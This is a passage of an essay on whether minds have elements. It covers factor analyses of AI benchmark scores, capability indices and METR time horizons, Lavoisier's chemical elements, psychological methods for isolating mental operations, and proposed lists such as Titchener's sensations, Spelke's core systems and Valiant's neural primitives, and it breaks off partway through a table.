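He also looked for trade-offs by removing the first component and correlating what was left. Seven of the ten correlations became negative, and he concluded that models gain in one ability at the expense of another. However, the method makes negative correlations almost inevitable. The five benchmarks have nearly equal loadings, so removing the component is much like subtracting each model's average from its scores. A student with 90 in one subject and 80 in four others is 8 points above her average in one and 2 below it in the rest, even though her high score did not lower the others. With five tests, this effect alone produces an average correlation of about −.25, close to Krakauer's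 average of −.24.

MATH and GPQA Diamond were an exception to the average and remained positively correlated (.59), as did GSM8K and HumanEval (.53). This suggests that one group of tests measures hard reasoning and another measures routine step-by-step work. But the correlation between MATH and GPQA Diamond fell from .92 in the first period to .13 in the next, so at least the hard reasoning group may depend on which models were in the sample.

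### Correcting for date and size

Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed a larger and newer set of models. The data came from the 6 July 2026 leaderboard of Artificial Analysis, a company that runs all models through the same tests. Zhu found 96 configurations, representing 89 distinct models, with scores on all twelve benchmarks. A configuration is a model at one setting, such as high or low reasoning effort. Four of the benchmarks imitate paid work. These include GDPval, in which judges compare pieces of professional work, and a test of banking procedures.

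Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, with an average correlation of .79. Release date accounted for about half the variation in models' scores on the leading factor. When Zhu removed the date trend from each benchmark, the leading factor's share of the common variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. This drop of 14.9 points was just under the 15-point threshold Zhu had set before seeing the data. The estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from a rise of 5 points to a fall of 33. When the data had one row for each distinct model, the drop was 24 points.

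This correction can remove too much. Newer models are better partly because their developers found better methods, and subtracting the trend removes that progress along with any coincidence of timing. It leaves the differences among models of about the same age, which matter most to a buyer choosing among such models.

Kearns corrected for size instead, using the scores of 4,395 openly available models on 19 short tasks, such as spotting sarcasm and keeping track of shuffled objects. The average correlation between tasks fell from .64 to .48 after the correction. Size alone accounted for between 12% and 52% of the variation in scores, depending on the task.

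Kearns argues that the dominant factor in studies like these is largely a proxy for the size of the language model. In an ordinary factor analysis of his data, one factor accounted for 72% of the shared variance. His own analysis, which includes size, had two large factors instead, which accounted for 41% and 36%. But he had also rescaled the scores so that a rise from 95% to 98% counts for more than a rise from 50% to 53%. With the rescaled scores and no correction for size, the two largest factors accounted for 41% and 37%. The dominant factor therefore split because of the new scale, not because Kearns included size.

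### How the rule changes the count

Researchers need a rule for deciding which factors are worth keeping, and common rules can disagree about the same data:

- *Kaiser's rule* keeps every factor with an eigenvalue above 1, which means that it captures more variation than a single test.
- *Parallel analysis* keeps a factor only if its eigenvalue is larger than random data of the same size would usually produce.
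- *The Bayesian information criterion* (BIC) compares how well different numbers of factors fit the data and subtracts a penalty for each extra one.

In one of Krakauer's analyses, with nine models and six benchmarks, the second eigenvalue was 1.49. Kaiser's rule, which keeps factors with eigenvalues above 1, would keep the second factor. Parallel analysis rejects it, because randomly shuffled scores gave a second eigenvalue of at least 1.92 in one shuffle in twenty. In Zhu's data the second eigenvalue was 0.91, so both rules keep only one factor, but a four-factor model has the best BIC.

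Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, tested 60 models on 44 tasks and kept eight factors, more than any other study mentioned here. They chose the number using Kaiser's rule and a requirement that the factors together explain 85% of the variance. They had language models suggest a name for each factor, such as "long-document comprehension" and "social and ethical judgment". Tasks that look alike sometimes fall under different factors. GPQA and TriviaQA both consist of questions and answers, but GPQA falls under graduate-level reasoning and TriviaQA under finding evidence in long documents. Two models with almost the same overall rating from human users had very different profiles across the factors.

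Eight factors are probably too many to treat as established. Random scores for 60 models on 44 tasks would produce more than a dozen eigenvalues above 1, so Kaiser's rule gives little protection against chance here. Maimon and colleagues also assume that their factors are uncorrelated, which spreads any general factor across the eight. They say they chose the number partly to make the results easy to interpret, and they don't claim it is the only correct number.

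Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, used an earlier set of scores from Artificial Analysis and found a single factor with 75% of the variance. The results so far look like this:

| Study | Models | Tests | Rule | Factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | Parallel analysis | 1 |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | Parallel analysis or Kaiser's rule | 1 |
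| Zhu | 96 | 12 | BIC | 4 |
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Parallel analysis | 3 |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | Parallel analysis | 5 |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 | Kaiser's rule and 85% of variance | 8 |

Even parallel analysis gives one, three or five factors, depending on the data. One reason is sample size. With thousands of models, chance produces smaller eigenvalues, so weaker factors pass the test. The choice of tasks also matters, because a study can find a factor for tracking objects only if it includes several tasks of that kind. The number of factors therefore describes a table of scores rather than how many abilities a model has.

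### Better prediction from several factors

Zhu added a test that doesn't depend on a rule for keeping factors. If one number captured everything that benchmarks have in common, several factors should predict a new benchmark no better than an overall average does. For each benchmark that imitates paid work, the procedure was as follows:

1. Zhu hid that benchmark and kept the other eleven.
2. Zhu set aside a fifth of the models and extracted three factors from the scores of the rest.
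3. A statistical model learned to predict the hidden benchmark from the three factors, and another learned to predict it from the average of the eleven scores.
4. Both then predicted the hidden scores of the models that Zhu had set aside, and the process was repeated for each fifth.

The average already explained 77% of the variation, and the three factors explained 81%. The gain is small but unlikely to be due to chance, because the 95% interval for the reduction in squared error (0.019 to 0.055) excludes zero. The three factors also improved predictions for seven of the other eight benchmarks, so the average leaves out information that helps predict most of the set.

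These results come from linear methods, which add up the factors with fixed weights. When Zhu used methods based on decision trees, the average predicted better than the factors on all four benchmarks. The advantage of several factors therefore depends on the prediction method, although the tree methods were less accurate overall and may have had too few models to learn from.

Zhu's finding of a single factor is compatible with the better predictions he got from three. Parallel analysis tests whether a second pattern is stronger than the second pattern chance would usually produce in a table of that size. A weaker pattern can still improve predictions a little. For example, a house's floor area may explain most of its price, and its distance from a station may still improve an estimate by a few per cent. Zhu's result doesn't show that paid work requires a separate ability, though, because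 three of the four work-like benchmarks were among the eleven used for each prediction, and predictions for the academic benchmarks improved as well.

### Tests that look for separate abilities

Standard benchmarks may also produce one factor because they resemble each other. Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models three tests that psychologists designed to isolate particular abilities in people. One used puzzles like Raven's matrices. In another, the model had to find tokens hidden in boxes without reopening boxes it should have ruled out. The third was a card-sorting game in which the rule changed without warning.

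A model's overall score on the three tests correlated .86 with its average on standard benchmarks, but its score on the picture version of the matrices barely correlated with that average (.09). In people, the reasoning that Raven's matrices measure correlates with many other abilities. The low correlation in models suggests that their general factor isn't the same as human *g*, but ten models are too few to be confident of this.

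People and models can also fail the box test for different reasons. Eleven people scored 0.90 out of 1 from memory and 0.98 when they could see their earlier moves. The models always had a record of their moves, yet several scored close to zero on the harder picture version. Haznitrama and colleagues conclude that people struggle to remember the state of the game, while models struggle to use information they already have. But GPT-5's score rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when the researchers added a written description to the picture, so much of its difficulty may have been in reading the picture.

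Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation*, build ability profiles of language models without factor analysis. They rate each question on 18 scales, according to how much it requires abilities such as reasoning or particular kinds of knowledge. A question about a rare disease might require a lot of medical knowledge and little reasoning. They then measure how a model's success rate falls as each demand rises. The model's ability on a scale is roughly the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. They applied the method to 15 language models and 63 tasks, and used the ratings to predict whether a model would answer a new question correctly.

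A profile of this kind depends much less on which other models took the tests. Adding fifty weak models to a factor analysis can change the correlations and every model's score on the general factor, but it doesn't change a rating of how much medical knowledge a question requires. The drawback is that the researchers choose the 18 scales in advance. Good predictions would show that the scales are useful, but a different set might predict just as well. Questions that demand a lot on one scale also often demand a lot on others.

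### One number for AI progress

People who follow AI often want a single number for a model's capability. Epoch AI, a research institute, publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which places models on one scale even if they weren't all tested on the same benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by Anson Ho and colleagues, describes the approach and combines 38 benchmarks and 179 models. Each model gets one value for capability and each benchmark gets one for difficulty, and the benchmarks are linked through models tested on several of them. As Zhu notes, this approach assumes a single dimension from the start.

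Epoch AI gives GPT-4, from March 2023, a score of 125.8 in *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. Its page *GPT-6 Astra* gives GPT-6 Astra a score of 167 in September 2026. Reweighting the benchmarks is unlikely to reverse a gap this large, but it might reverse the order of two models a point or two apart. The scale has no natural zero, so it is meaningless to say that GPT-6 Astra is a third more intelligent than GPT-4.

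METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a time horizon instead. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and finds the task length at which a model succeeds in half its attempts. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put GPT-4 at 3.5 minutes and GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 214 minutes. By May 2026 an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had reached at least 16 hours. METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable because its tasks are too short.

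The January figures imply that the horizon has doubled about every seven months since 2019 and every 89 days since 2024. In March METR corrected its method, lowering recent values by up to 20%. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) gives a doubling time of 4.2 months for a stricter version of the measure, which requires an 80% success rate.

Kelly wrote in 2017 that no measure of AI's output was growing exponentially. That statement is out of date, because METR's time horizon is growing exponentially. This doesn't affect his broader objection to a single scale, since a time horizon based mostly on software tasks doesn't measure general intelligence.

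The shape of progress also depends on the units. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, the time horizon doubled about six times while Epoch's index rose by 24 points, or roughly four points per doubling, so the same progress looks exponential in minutes and steady in index points.

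## What would count as an element of cognition

Test scores measure how well minds perform, but not what minds consist of. To find out whether cognition has elements, researchers need a rule for recognising one. Chemists adopted such a rule for chemical elements in the 1780s, more than a century before anyone knew what was inside an atom.

### Lavoisier's rule

In *Preface to Elements of Chemistry* (1789), Antoine Lavoisier defined an element as "the last point which analysis is capable of reaching", because he thought chemists almost certainly knew nothing about the indivisible atoms of matter. By this definition, a substance counts as an element as long as nobody can take it apart, and chemists shouldn't assume that it has parts until an experiment reveals them.

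The table of simple substances in Lavoisier's *Elements of Chemistry* has 33 entries. Twenty-three of them, including oxygen and gold, are still elements, and three were placeholders for substances that nobody had isolated. Five were earths, such as lime and magnesia, which later chemists showed to be compounds containing oxygen, as Lavoisier had guessed. The last two were light and caloric, his name for the substance of heat, and neither is a substance. A proposed element of cognition could fail by having hidden parts, as lime does, or by naming an effect that people mistook for an ingredient, as caloric does.

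Lavoisier's book appeared six years after he helped remove water from the list of elements. On The Technium, Kelly credits electricity with splitting water, but the dates don't fit. Le Moyne College's *Water is not an element* translates a report of the paper Lavoisier read to the French Academy on 12 November 1783. He and Pierre-Simon Laplace had burned hydrogen and oxygen in a closed glass bell and collected about 19 grams of water, which roughly matched the weight of the two gases. Lavoisier then left water and clean iron filings together in a vessel without air. The iron rusted, which meant it had taken oxygen from the water, and hydrogen was left over.

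Splitting water with electricity came later. de Levie (1999), in *The electrolysis of water*, credits two Dutchmen, a merchant and a doctor, who published their experiment in 1789. They passed discharges from a friction generator through a tube of water until gas collected at the top, and a spark then turned the gas back into water. William Nicholson and Anthony Carlisle, who usually get the credit, did the same in 1800 with Alessandro Volta's new battery. The English chemist Henry Cavendish had used an electric spark to combine the two gases before any of them, so electricity did contribute to the discovery, but by making water rather than splitting it. Kelly's account fits potassium and sodium much better, because Humphry Davy first obtained both metals with a battery, in 1807.

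The battery even reopened, for a while, the question of whether water is an element. *Is Water H₂O? (2)*, by Granados Mateo, explains that the hydrogen appeared at one wire and the oxygen at another nearly two inches away, with no sign of anything happening in between. Johann Ritter concluded that water was an element that combined with negative electricity to make hydrogen and with positive electricity to make oxygen. He was wrong, but the experiment alone didn't refute him, because getting two substances out of a third doesn't prove that the third is a compound of them. Lavoisier had better evidence, because he had also made water from hydrogen and oxygen and checked the weights. Psychologists who try to divide a mental process into parts have no comparable way to check their results.

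### Four criteria

Kelly wants elements that minds can combine in different ways, which suggests four criteria for a cognitive element:

1. It has no simpler cognitive parts.
2. It can change or fail on its own, while other elements carry on as before.
3. It serves many tasks.
4. It stays the same in different combinations.

Oxygen meets the chemical version of each criterion. No chemical reaction breaks it down, a smelter can remove it from iron ore and keep the iron, it occurs in both rust and sugar, and oxygen from water is the same as oxygen in air.

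One criterion isn't enough to identify an element of cognition. After some strokes, people can no longer read but can still write and understand speech, so reading can be lost on its own. But it fails a second criterion because it has simpler parts, such as recognising letters and connecting them with sounds. People can also lose the ability to recognise faces separately, but that ability fails a third criterion because it serves few other tasks.

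The criterion that an element must serve many tasks is the easiest to challenge. Neon forms no stable compounds, but it is still an element. Likewise, an operation that bats use only to interpret echoes could be as basic as any other. Kelly still needs this criterion, because an element with only one use would contribute little to the many kinds of mind he expects.

In *Separate modifiability, mental modules, and the use of pure and composite measures*, Sternberg (2001) presents a method that defines two parts of a mental process as modules if and only if each can be changed without changing the other. He points out that a process nobody can modify won't show up as a module, so failing to isolate a process doesn't prove that it doesn't exist. He also lets researchers divide a module into smaller ones, so a module isn't necessarily an element.

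### Four meanings of "working memory"

Psychologists use the same name for very different things. Suppose someone hears the digits 4, 7, 2 and has to repeat them backwards. A psychologist might say that this takes working memory, and could mean any of the following:

| Meaning | In the case of working memory |
|---|---|
| Factor | Whatever makes people who do well on one memory-span test tend to do well on others |
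| Faculty | The ability to keep information in mind while using it |
| Processing operation | A step such as linking 7 to the second position, or replacing an old item with a new one |
| Brain mechanism | Neurons that go on firing after the digits have stopped |

Three of these correspond to the levels of explanation that the neuroscientist David Marr introduced with Tomaso Poggio in the 1970s. *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues, 2024) uses the same levels for brains and artificial neural networks. A faculty belongs to the level that describes what a system does and why, an operation to the level that describes the steps it takes, and a mechanism to the level that describes the physical parts that carry out those steps. A factor, such as *g*, belongs to none of the levels because it describes differences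 between people.

The same faculty can depend on different operations. One person may reverse a list of digits by repeating them silently, and another by picturing them in a row and reading from the right. Kelly's examples of elements, such as long-term memory and advance planning, are faculties. Faculties are defined by what a mind can achieve, so two minds could both plan ahead without sharing any steps. If minds have parts that they can share and recombine, those parts are most likely operations.

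### Subtracting one task from another

Researchers can't observe a mental operation directly, so they have often tried to time it. In 1850 Hermann von Helmholtz measured the speed of human nerves by giving people weak electric shocks and timing their reactions. People reacted later to a shock on the big toe than to one at the base of the spine, and he attributed the delay to the extra length of nerve, which gave a speed of about 60 metres per second. His calculation assumes that the brain takes equally long to deal with both shocks. Other researchers who used the same reasoning in the 1860s got 34 and 26 metres per second, so subtracting reaction times could give very different answers even for something as simple as a nerve.

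One of them, the Dutch physiologist Franciscus Donders, applied subtraction to thought itself. He used three tasks with spoken syllables:

- When a listener knew that the syllable would be "ki" and had only to repeat it, the reaction took 201 milliseconds.
- When any of several syllables might come and the listener had to repeat only "ki", it took 237.
- When the listener had to repeat whichever syllable came, it took 284.

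Donders concluded that telling the syllables apart took 36 milliseconds and choosing what to say took another 47.

The weak premise, which psychologists call pure insertion, is that a harder task adds a step and leaves all the others unchanged. In the second task, the listener can get his mouth ready to say "ki" before he hears anything, but in the third he doesn't know which syllable to prepare. Donders may therefore have attributed all 47 milliseconds to the added step when some of them came from the listener being less prepared.

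### Sternberg's additive factors

Sternberg avoids that premise by keeping the task the same and making its stages easier or harder. Suppose a task has two separate stages, recognising a digit and choosing a response. If a blurred digit adds 50 milliseconds to the reaction time and an awkward response adds 100, the two together should add 150. If they add much more or less than that, the two changes probably affect the same stage.

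He illustrates the method with an experiment by Andries Sanders and colleagues from 1982. Sixteen people saw the digits 2 to 5 as patterns of dots and named them aloud. The researchers varied three things:

- *The picture.* The digits were either clean or obscured by extra dots.
- *The rule.* People said either the digit's own name or a different one, such as "three" for 2 and "four" for 3.
- *Sleep.* People had either slept normally or spent the night awake in the laboratory.

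Sleep loss slowed reactions by 17 milliseconds when the digits were clean and by 98 when they were obscured. But it barely changed how much the unfamiliar names slowed people, and the extra dots slowed them by about the same amount under both naming rules. Sternberg infers that the task has at least two stages. Sleep loss and extra dots both affect the stage that identifies the digit, while the naming rule affects the stage that selects the response. He finds it surprising that a night without sleep should slow one stage but not the other, since one would expect tired people to do everything more slowly.

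As a further check, he looked at the time of day. Its effect depended on the picture and on sleep but not on the naming rule, as expected if time of day also acts on the identification stage.

The additive-factors method has its own weak premise, that one stage finishes before the next begins. In 1979 James McClelland showed that processes that run at the same time and pass on partial results can also produce nearly additive reaction times. The method also depends on showing that something has no effect, which takes very precise data. Sternberg says conclusions from any single application are tentative. Even if this one is right, identifying a digit is a large piece of cognition and probably not an element.

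### What brain damage can separate

A double dissociation occurs when one patient fails at one task and manages another, and a second patient does the reverse. A famous example involves memory. After surgeons removed parts of Henry Molaison's temporal lobes in 1953, he could still repeat a short string of digits but couldn't form lasting memories of new events. A patient known as K.F., whom Tim Shallice and Elizabeth Warrington described in 1970, could repeat only one or two digits but had normal long-term learning. K.F.'s case was a serious problem for the theory that information can reach long-term memory only through short-term memory.

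John Dunn and Kim Kirsner showed in 1988 that a double dissociation doesn't always require two processes. Suppose two tasks depend on a single process, whose strength runs from 0 to 10. On the easy task, scores rise from 0% at strength 0 to 100% at strength 5 and then stay there. On the hard task, scores stay at 0% up to strength 5 and then rise to 100% at strength 10.

| Group | Strength | Easy task | Hard task |
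|---|---|---|---|
| Rested children | 4 | 80% | 0% |
| Tired children | 2 | 40% | 0% |
| Adults in a quiet room | 10 | 100% | 100% |
| Adults in a noisy room | 7 | 100% | 40% |

Tiredness seems to harm only the easy task, and noise seems to harm only the hard one. Both effects come from the same process, though a researcher might conclude that the tasks use different processes.

The two memory patients are harder to explain this way, because each did worse than healthy people at a task the other could do. If the two tasks needed different amounts of a single process, the patient with less of it could not have done better at either one. Dunn and Kirsner recommended looking for a pattern they called reversed association, in which scores on two tasks rise together across some conditions and move in opposite directions across others. A single process can't produce this pattern if having more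 of it always moves a given score in the same direction. The pattern shows that at least two processes are at work, but it doesn't identify them or show that either task measures just one.

Sternberg makes the same complaint about comparing tasks in general. Psychologists need a theory of the steps in each task before they can learn anything about those steps from a dissociation, and the dissociation is only a weak test of that theory. Damage to a system can also produce symptoms that don't correspond to any part. The psychologist Richard Gregory gave the example of a radio that howls when someone removes a resistor, which doesn't show that the resistor's function was to suppress howling.

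### Whether psychology's categories match the brain

Brain scans could confirm a list of mental operations if each operation had its own place in the brain. Cathy Price and Karl Friston argued in 2005 that psychologists' labels for brain regions were too narrow. Part of the left fusiform gyrus, on the underside of the brain, responds to written words, and some researchers had named it after that function. But it also responds when people name pictures or read Braille by touch. Price and Friston proposed that a label should cover everything a region does, and suggested "sensorimotor integration" for this one. Their label fits more of the evidence, but it is too general to explain much about what the region contributes to reading.

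Russell Poldrack showed in 2006 how little activity in a brain region can reveal about what someone is doing. He searched a database of imaging results for Broca's area, which textbooks associate with language. It was active in 166 of 869 comparisons that involved language and in 199 of 2,353 that didn't. If the chance that a person is using language starts at 50%, activity in Broca's area raises it only to 69%. Poldrack and his colleagues later began the Cognitive Atlas, an online database of mental concepts and the tasks researchers use to measure them. It makes psychologists' assumptions explicit, which helps others test them. But an entry shows only that researchers use a concept, not that the brain has a matching part.

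In 2010 Michael Anderson proposed his theory of neural reuse to explain this poor match. It holds that the brain constantly puts old circuits to new uses. He analysed 1,469 brain-imaging experiments in 11 domains, such as vision, language and mathematics, and found that a typical region of the cortex was active in nine of them. He distinguishes what a region does from what the brain uses it for. For example, circuits that keep track of separate fingers may also help to represent numbers.

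Neural reuse suggests that some elements of cognition serve many tasks. But people may have no words for these elements, which would be a problem for lists such as Kelly's. The evidence is also coarse, because a region of this size contains many millions of neurons, and two tasks could activate it without sharing any of them.

William Uttal was much more pessimistic in *The New Phrenology* (2001). He argued that psychologists have never agreed on the components of the mind, and that the components they report may be products of their tasks and definitions. He also thought the brain's parts interact so strongly that removing one can't reveal what it does. The philosopher William Bechtel replied that scientists often start with a poor division into parts and correct it as they learn more. Chemistry supports Bechtel, since Lavoisier's table was useful even though ten of its 33 entries weren't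 known elements. Uttal's argument is a good reason to distrust any current list, but it doesn't show that a correct list is impossible.

More recently, Vilas and colleagues accept that brain circuits rarely match cognitive functions one to one, and propose that researchers use their categories of cognition and their maps of the brain to revise each other. For example, speech scientists had long suspected that listeners must cut a continuous stream of sound into segments. Neuroscientists made progress on how the brain does this when they looked at rhythms in the activity of groups of neurons instead of concentrating on individual connections.

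In 2021, Elizabeth Beam and colleagues used a computer to derive categories from the wording and brain locations in nearly 20,000 published imaging articles. In articles the computer hadn't used, the links between these categories and brain structures held up better than links based on the leading expert frameworks. However, because the wording came from researchers who already used psychology's vocabulary, the method can regroup familiar concepts but can't easily reveal one that nobody has named.

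### More than one complete set

Even a list of operations that could account for everything a mind does might not be the only such list. Digital logic provides a simple example. A logic gate takes in ones and zeros and puts out a one or a zero. An AND gate gives 1 only if both inputs are 1, an OR gate gives 1 if at least one of them is, and a NOT gate reverses its single input. NAND gives the opposite of AND, and NOR the opposite of OR. An engineer can build every possible logic circuit from NAND gates alone or from NOR gates alone:

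| Operation | NAND gates needed | NOR gates needed |
|---|---|---|
| NOT | 1 | 1 |
| AND | 2 | 3 |
| OR | 3 | 2 |
| NAND | 1 | 4 |
| NOR | 4 | 1 |

NOR can be built from four NANDs, and NAND from four NORs. Neither is simpler in itself, so the criterion that an element has no simpler parts gives no answer until someone has chosen which gates to treat as basic. Chemists don't have this problem because a compound weighs more than any one of its ingredients, so hydrogen can be a part of water but water can't be a part of hydrogen. Logic has no equivalent of weight to show which gate is the element and which is the compound.

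The same could be true of cognition. One theorist might treat comparing two items as basic and explain searching memory as a series of comparisons. Another might treat searching as basic and explain comparing as a search for differences. If both theories predicted the same behaviour, we couldn't use behaviour to choose between them.

The best reply is that a real machine is built from particular parts, and an engineer can open it and see which ones. The computer that guided the Apollo spacecraft to the Moon used NOR gates for its logic, and it would be a mistake to describe them as groups of NANDs. The number of transistors required can also be a reason to prefer one set. In the standard design for modern chips, a NAND gate takes four transistors and an AND gate takes six, because the AND gate is a NAND followed by a NOT. NAND is therefore physically simpler, although its name suggests a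 modified AND.

Timing can help show which gates a machine uses even if nobody opens it. In a circuit of NAND gates, a signal passes through one gate to compute NAND and at least three to compute NOR. In a circuit of NOR gates, these numbers are reversed. Someone with a good enough clock could tell the two machines apart, as long as every gate took equally long. Psychologists face a harder version of this problem because they don't know how long any mental operation takes, and their brain maps don't yet show which operations the wiring performs. The reply also applies to only one machine at a time. A squirrel, a person and a language model could each have a definite set of basic operations without all having the same set.

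### Elements that depend on their neighbours

Kelly doesn't think cognitive elements are as independent as logic gates. In his essay on The Technium, he writes that each element "requires the other elements as part of its identity". If he means this literally, an element might not stay the same in different combinations.

He may mean only that nobody can understand an element in isolation. A bishop in chess makes no sense without a board and other pieces, yet it moves diagonally in every position. Sternberg similarly distinguishes the information a process receives from what the process does with it. The stage that selects a response can begin only after another stage has identified the digit, and its result depends on that digit, but it can apply the same rule every time. Such elements would depend on their neighbours and still meet the criterion.

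Taken literally, Kelly's statement conflicts with his claim that an animal can lack some human elements and still have a better long-term memory than people. If the identity of long-term memory depends on the other elements, an animal without logical deduction would have a different element from the one people have, and the two couldn't be compared as more or less of the same thing. The same would be true of an AI built from a new selection of parts, because each part would become a different element in the new combination. To say that two minds share an element, or that one has more of it, Kelly has to allow that the element does the same job in both.

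## The lists of elements proposed so far

Psychologists and computer scientists have proposed lists of mental elements ranging from four items to more than 44,000. To count as an element, an item should have no simpler cognitive parts, be able to change or fail on its own, serve many tasks and stay the same in different combinations. Nobody has shown that any list meets all four criteria.

### Titchener's sensations

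Edward Titchener, an English psychologist at Cornell University, wanted to find the simplest parts of conscious experience. His trained observers looked at or listened to something under controlled conditions and described the experience itself. An observer who saw an apple had to report a patch of red of a certain brightness. Reporting an apple was what Titchener called the stimulus error.

In his 1896 textbook, *An Outline of Psychology*, Titchener counted more than 44,000 elementary sensations. Sight accounted for 32,820 of them and hearing for 11,600, while taste had only four: sweet, sour, salty and bitter. The totals for sight and hearing are large because he counted two colours or tones as different elements if people could tell them apart. He also treated images as elements of ideas, and feelings of pleasantness and unpleasantness as elements of emotions.

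A sensation of red meets two of the criteria fairly well, because it occurs in many experiences and observers couldn't break it down. But blindness removes thousands of sensations together, and nobody loses just one shade of green. A grey patch also looks lighter on a black background than on a white one, so even a simple sensation can depend on its surroundings.

Most of the 44,000 sensations look more like points on a scale than ingredients. Three dimensions (hue, brightness and saturation) are enough to place every colour, just as a thermometer can show hundreds of temperatures without there being hundreds of kinds of heat. Titchener himself moved towards this view, and by about 1918 he had dropped elements from his lectures and was describing experience by dimensions such as quality, intensity and duration.

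Titchener's programme was already in trouble because of a dispute about thinking. In 1901 Karl Marbe, at Würzburg in Germany, asked people to lift two weights, say which was heavier and describe what had gone through their minds. They usually judged correctly, but they couldn't report any sensation or image that amounted to the judgement. After more experiments, the Würzburg psychologists concluded that some thoughts contain no sensations or images. If they were right, his list left out an important part of thinking.

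Titchener's observers found faint images and feelings of muscular tension where the Würzburg observers had found nothing. Titchener said he could even picture the idea of meaning, as the blue-grey tip of a scoop digging into something dark and soft. Each side could accuse the other's observers of introspecting badly, and nobody could check, because people can observe only their own experience. In 1913 the American psychologist John Watson used disagreements like this to argue that psychologists should abandon introspection and study behaviour. Many of them did, and Titchener's school barely survived his death in 1927.

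### What babies may know from the start

Elizabeth Spelke, a psychologist at Harvard, looks for elements in the abilities babies have before they can talk. In 2007 she and Katherine Kinzler proposed four systems of core knowledge, for objects, actions, number and space, and suggested a fifth for social partners. Spelke's book *What Babies Know* (2022) lists six systems: objects, places, number, forms, agents and social beings. She separates places from forms because finding the way around a room and recognising a triangle seem to use different geometric information.

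Babies can't describe what they know, so researchers often measure how long babies look at an event, assuming that they look longer at surprising ones. In a 1992 experiment, Karen Wynn showed five-month-old babies a doll. A screen came up to hide it, and the babies saw a hand place a second doll behind the screen. Sometimes an experimenter secretly removed one of the dolls before the screen dropped. Babies looked longer when they then saw one doll than when they saw two. Other babies saw two dolls at the start and a hand taking one away, and they looked longer when two dolls remained. Wynn concluded that babies can add and subtract small numbers.

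Ann Wakeley, Susan Rivera and Jonas Langer repeated the experiment in 2000 and didn't find the effect. Wynn replied that differences in their procedure may have made the babies less attentive. Two years later, Leslie Cohen and Kathryn Marks suggested that Wynn had found the effect because babies like to look at what they have just seen. Her babies had looked longer at the number of dolls they had started with, whether one or two. A 2017 meta-analysis of a dozen studies found a modest effect in the direction Wynn reported, so her result probably isn't a fluke, but its cause is still disputed.

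Even if babies expect two dolls, they may be keeping track of each doll rather than adding. Spelke's theory has separate systems for objects and number, so researchers need a way to tell the two apart. In a 2002 experiment, Lisa Feigenson and colleagues put crackers one at a time into two containers and let babies aged 10 to 12 months crawl to one. The babies chose two crackers over one and three over two, but they chose at random between two and four. Yet six-month-olds can tell 8 dots from 16, the same ratio as two to four. This suggests that one system keeps exact track of up to about three objects and another estimates larger quantities. These results are some of the best evidence that two items on a proposed list are distinct.

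The evidence about social beings has held up less well. In 2007 Kiley Hamlin, Wynn and Paul Bloom showed babies a wooden shape with eyes struggling to climb a hill. One character pushed it up and another pushed it down. When the babies could reach for either character, all 12 six-month-olds and 14 of the 16 ten-month-olds chose the helper. In a replication by 37 laboratories, published in 2025, only 49% of 567 babies chose the helper. Babies may still have a system for recognising social partners, since a preference for helpful ones would be only part of it.

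Core systems may change independently, and similar limits in adults and some animals suggest that a system can stay the same in very different minds. But core systems are probably made of simpler parts. To expect a hidden doll to still be there, a baby has to separate it from the background, keep track of where it is and remember it. Each system also serves a limited range of tasks. The system for objects, for example, helps little in reading someone's intentions.

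### Operations on groups of neurons

Spelke's systems are each about a particular subject, such as number. The computer scientist Leslie Valiant looks for operations that could work on any subject. Valiant (2018), in *Towards Identifying the Systems-Level Primitives of Cortex by In-Circuit Testing*, compares the brain to a mobile phone, which nobody could understand by studying single bits. He expects thinking to depend on a few operations that involve groups of neurons, and he proposes four. In each case, A, B, C and D are sets of neurons chosen at random:

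- *Association.* After training, activity in A makes B active.
- *Supervised memorisation of conjunctions.* Activity in A and B together makes C active, but activity in only one of them doesn't.
- *Inductive learning of threshold functions.* From examples, the circuit learns which combinations of B, C and D should make A active. One possible rule is B + C + 2D ≥ 2, where each letter counts as 1 if the set is active and 0 if it isn't. D is then enough by itself, while B and C are enough only together.
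- *Hierarchical memory formation.* The brain itself assigns a new set, C, to represent A and B together. For example, if A represents "red" and B represents "berry", C can represent "red berry" and become part of further ideas.

Valiant chose these operations because mathematical analysis and computer simulations had shown that a network of randomly connected neurons could perform them. In the simulations, the network learned thousands of associations and other tasks, and learning the later ones did not disrupt the earlier ones. This shows that a brain could work this way, but not that human brains do.

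He therefore proposes testing the operations directly in the brain, as an engineer tests part of a circuit board with probes. To test association, researchers would repeatedly stimulate A and then B, perhaps a millisecond later. Then they would stimulate only A and see whether B became active. In 2017 Stephanie Seeman and colleagues tried something similar in the part of the primate cortex that deals with sensation and movement, but it didn't work reliably. Valiant points out that they tried only one size of neuron set and may have chosen the wrong area. Both explanations are reasonable, but they show how hard his theory is to refute, because a failure could be due to the size of the sets, the area or the timing.

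A success would also be hard to interpret. Valiant says it would be a remarkable coincidence if the cortex could perform these operations but didn't use them. But neurons may be able to learn many things from electrodes that they never learn in ordinary life.

The operations would serve many tasks, because the sets of neurons could represent anything. They may have simpler parts, however. Hierarchical memory formation includes memorising a conjunction, and a conjunction is a threshold rule, A + B ≥ 2. The operations differ mainly in how the brain learns them, from an instruction or from examples, and in who chooses the target set. As with logic gates, a different choice of basic operations might work just as well.

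### Six computations for staying alive

Page (2026), in *The Computational Primitives of Adaptation*, starts from what any creature must do to survive. His first filter was a rule of thumb he learned from the psychologist Allen Gardner, which asks whether an amoeba could do it. He then applied four criteria. A primitive must be necessary for survival, appear in lineages that evolved independently, depend on biological machinery that evolution has preserved, and not be a combination of other primitives on the list. Six candidates passed:

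| Primitive | What it does | Example in an amoeba |
|---|---|---|
| Arouse | Matches energy to demand | Changes its metabolism when food or a threat is near |
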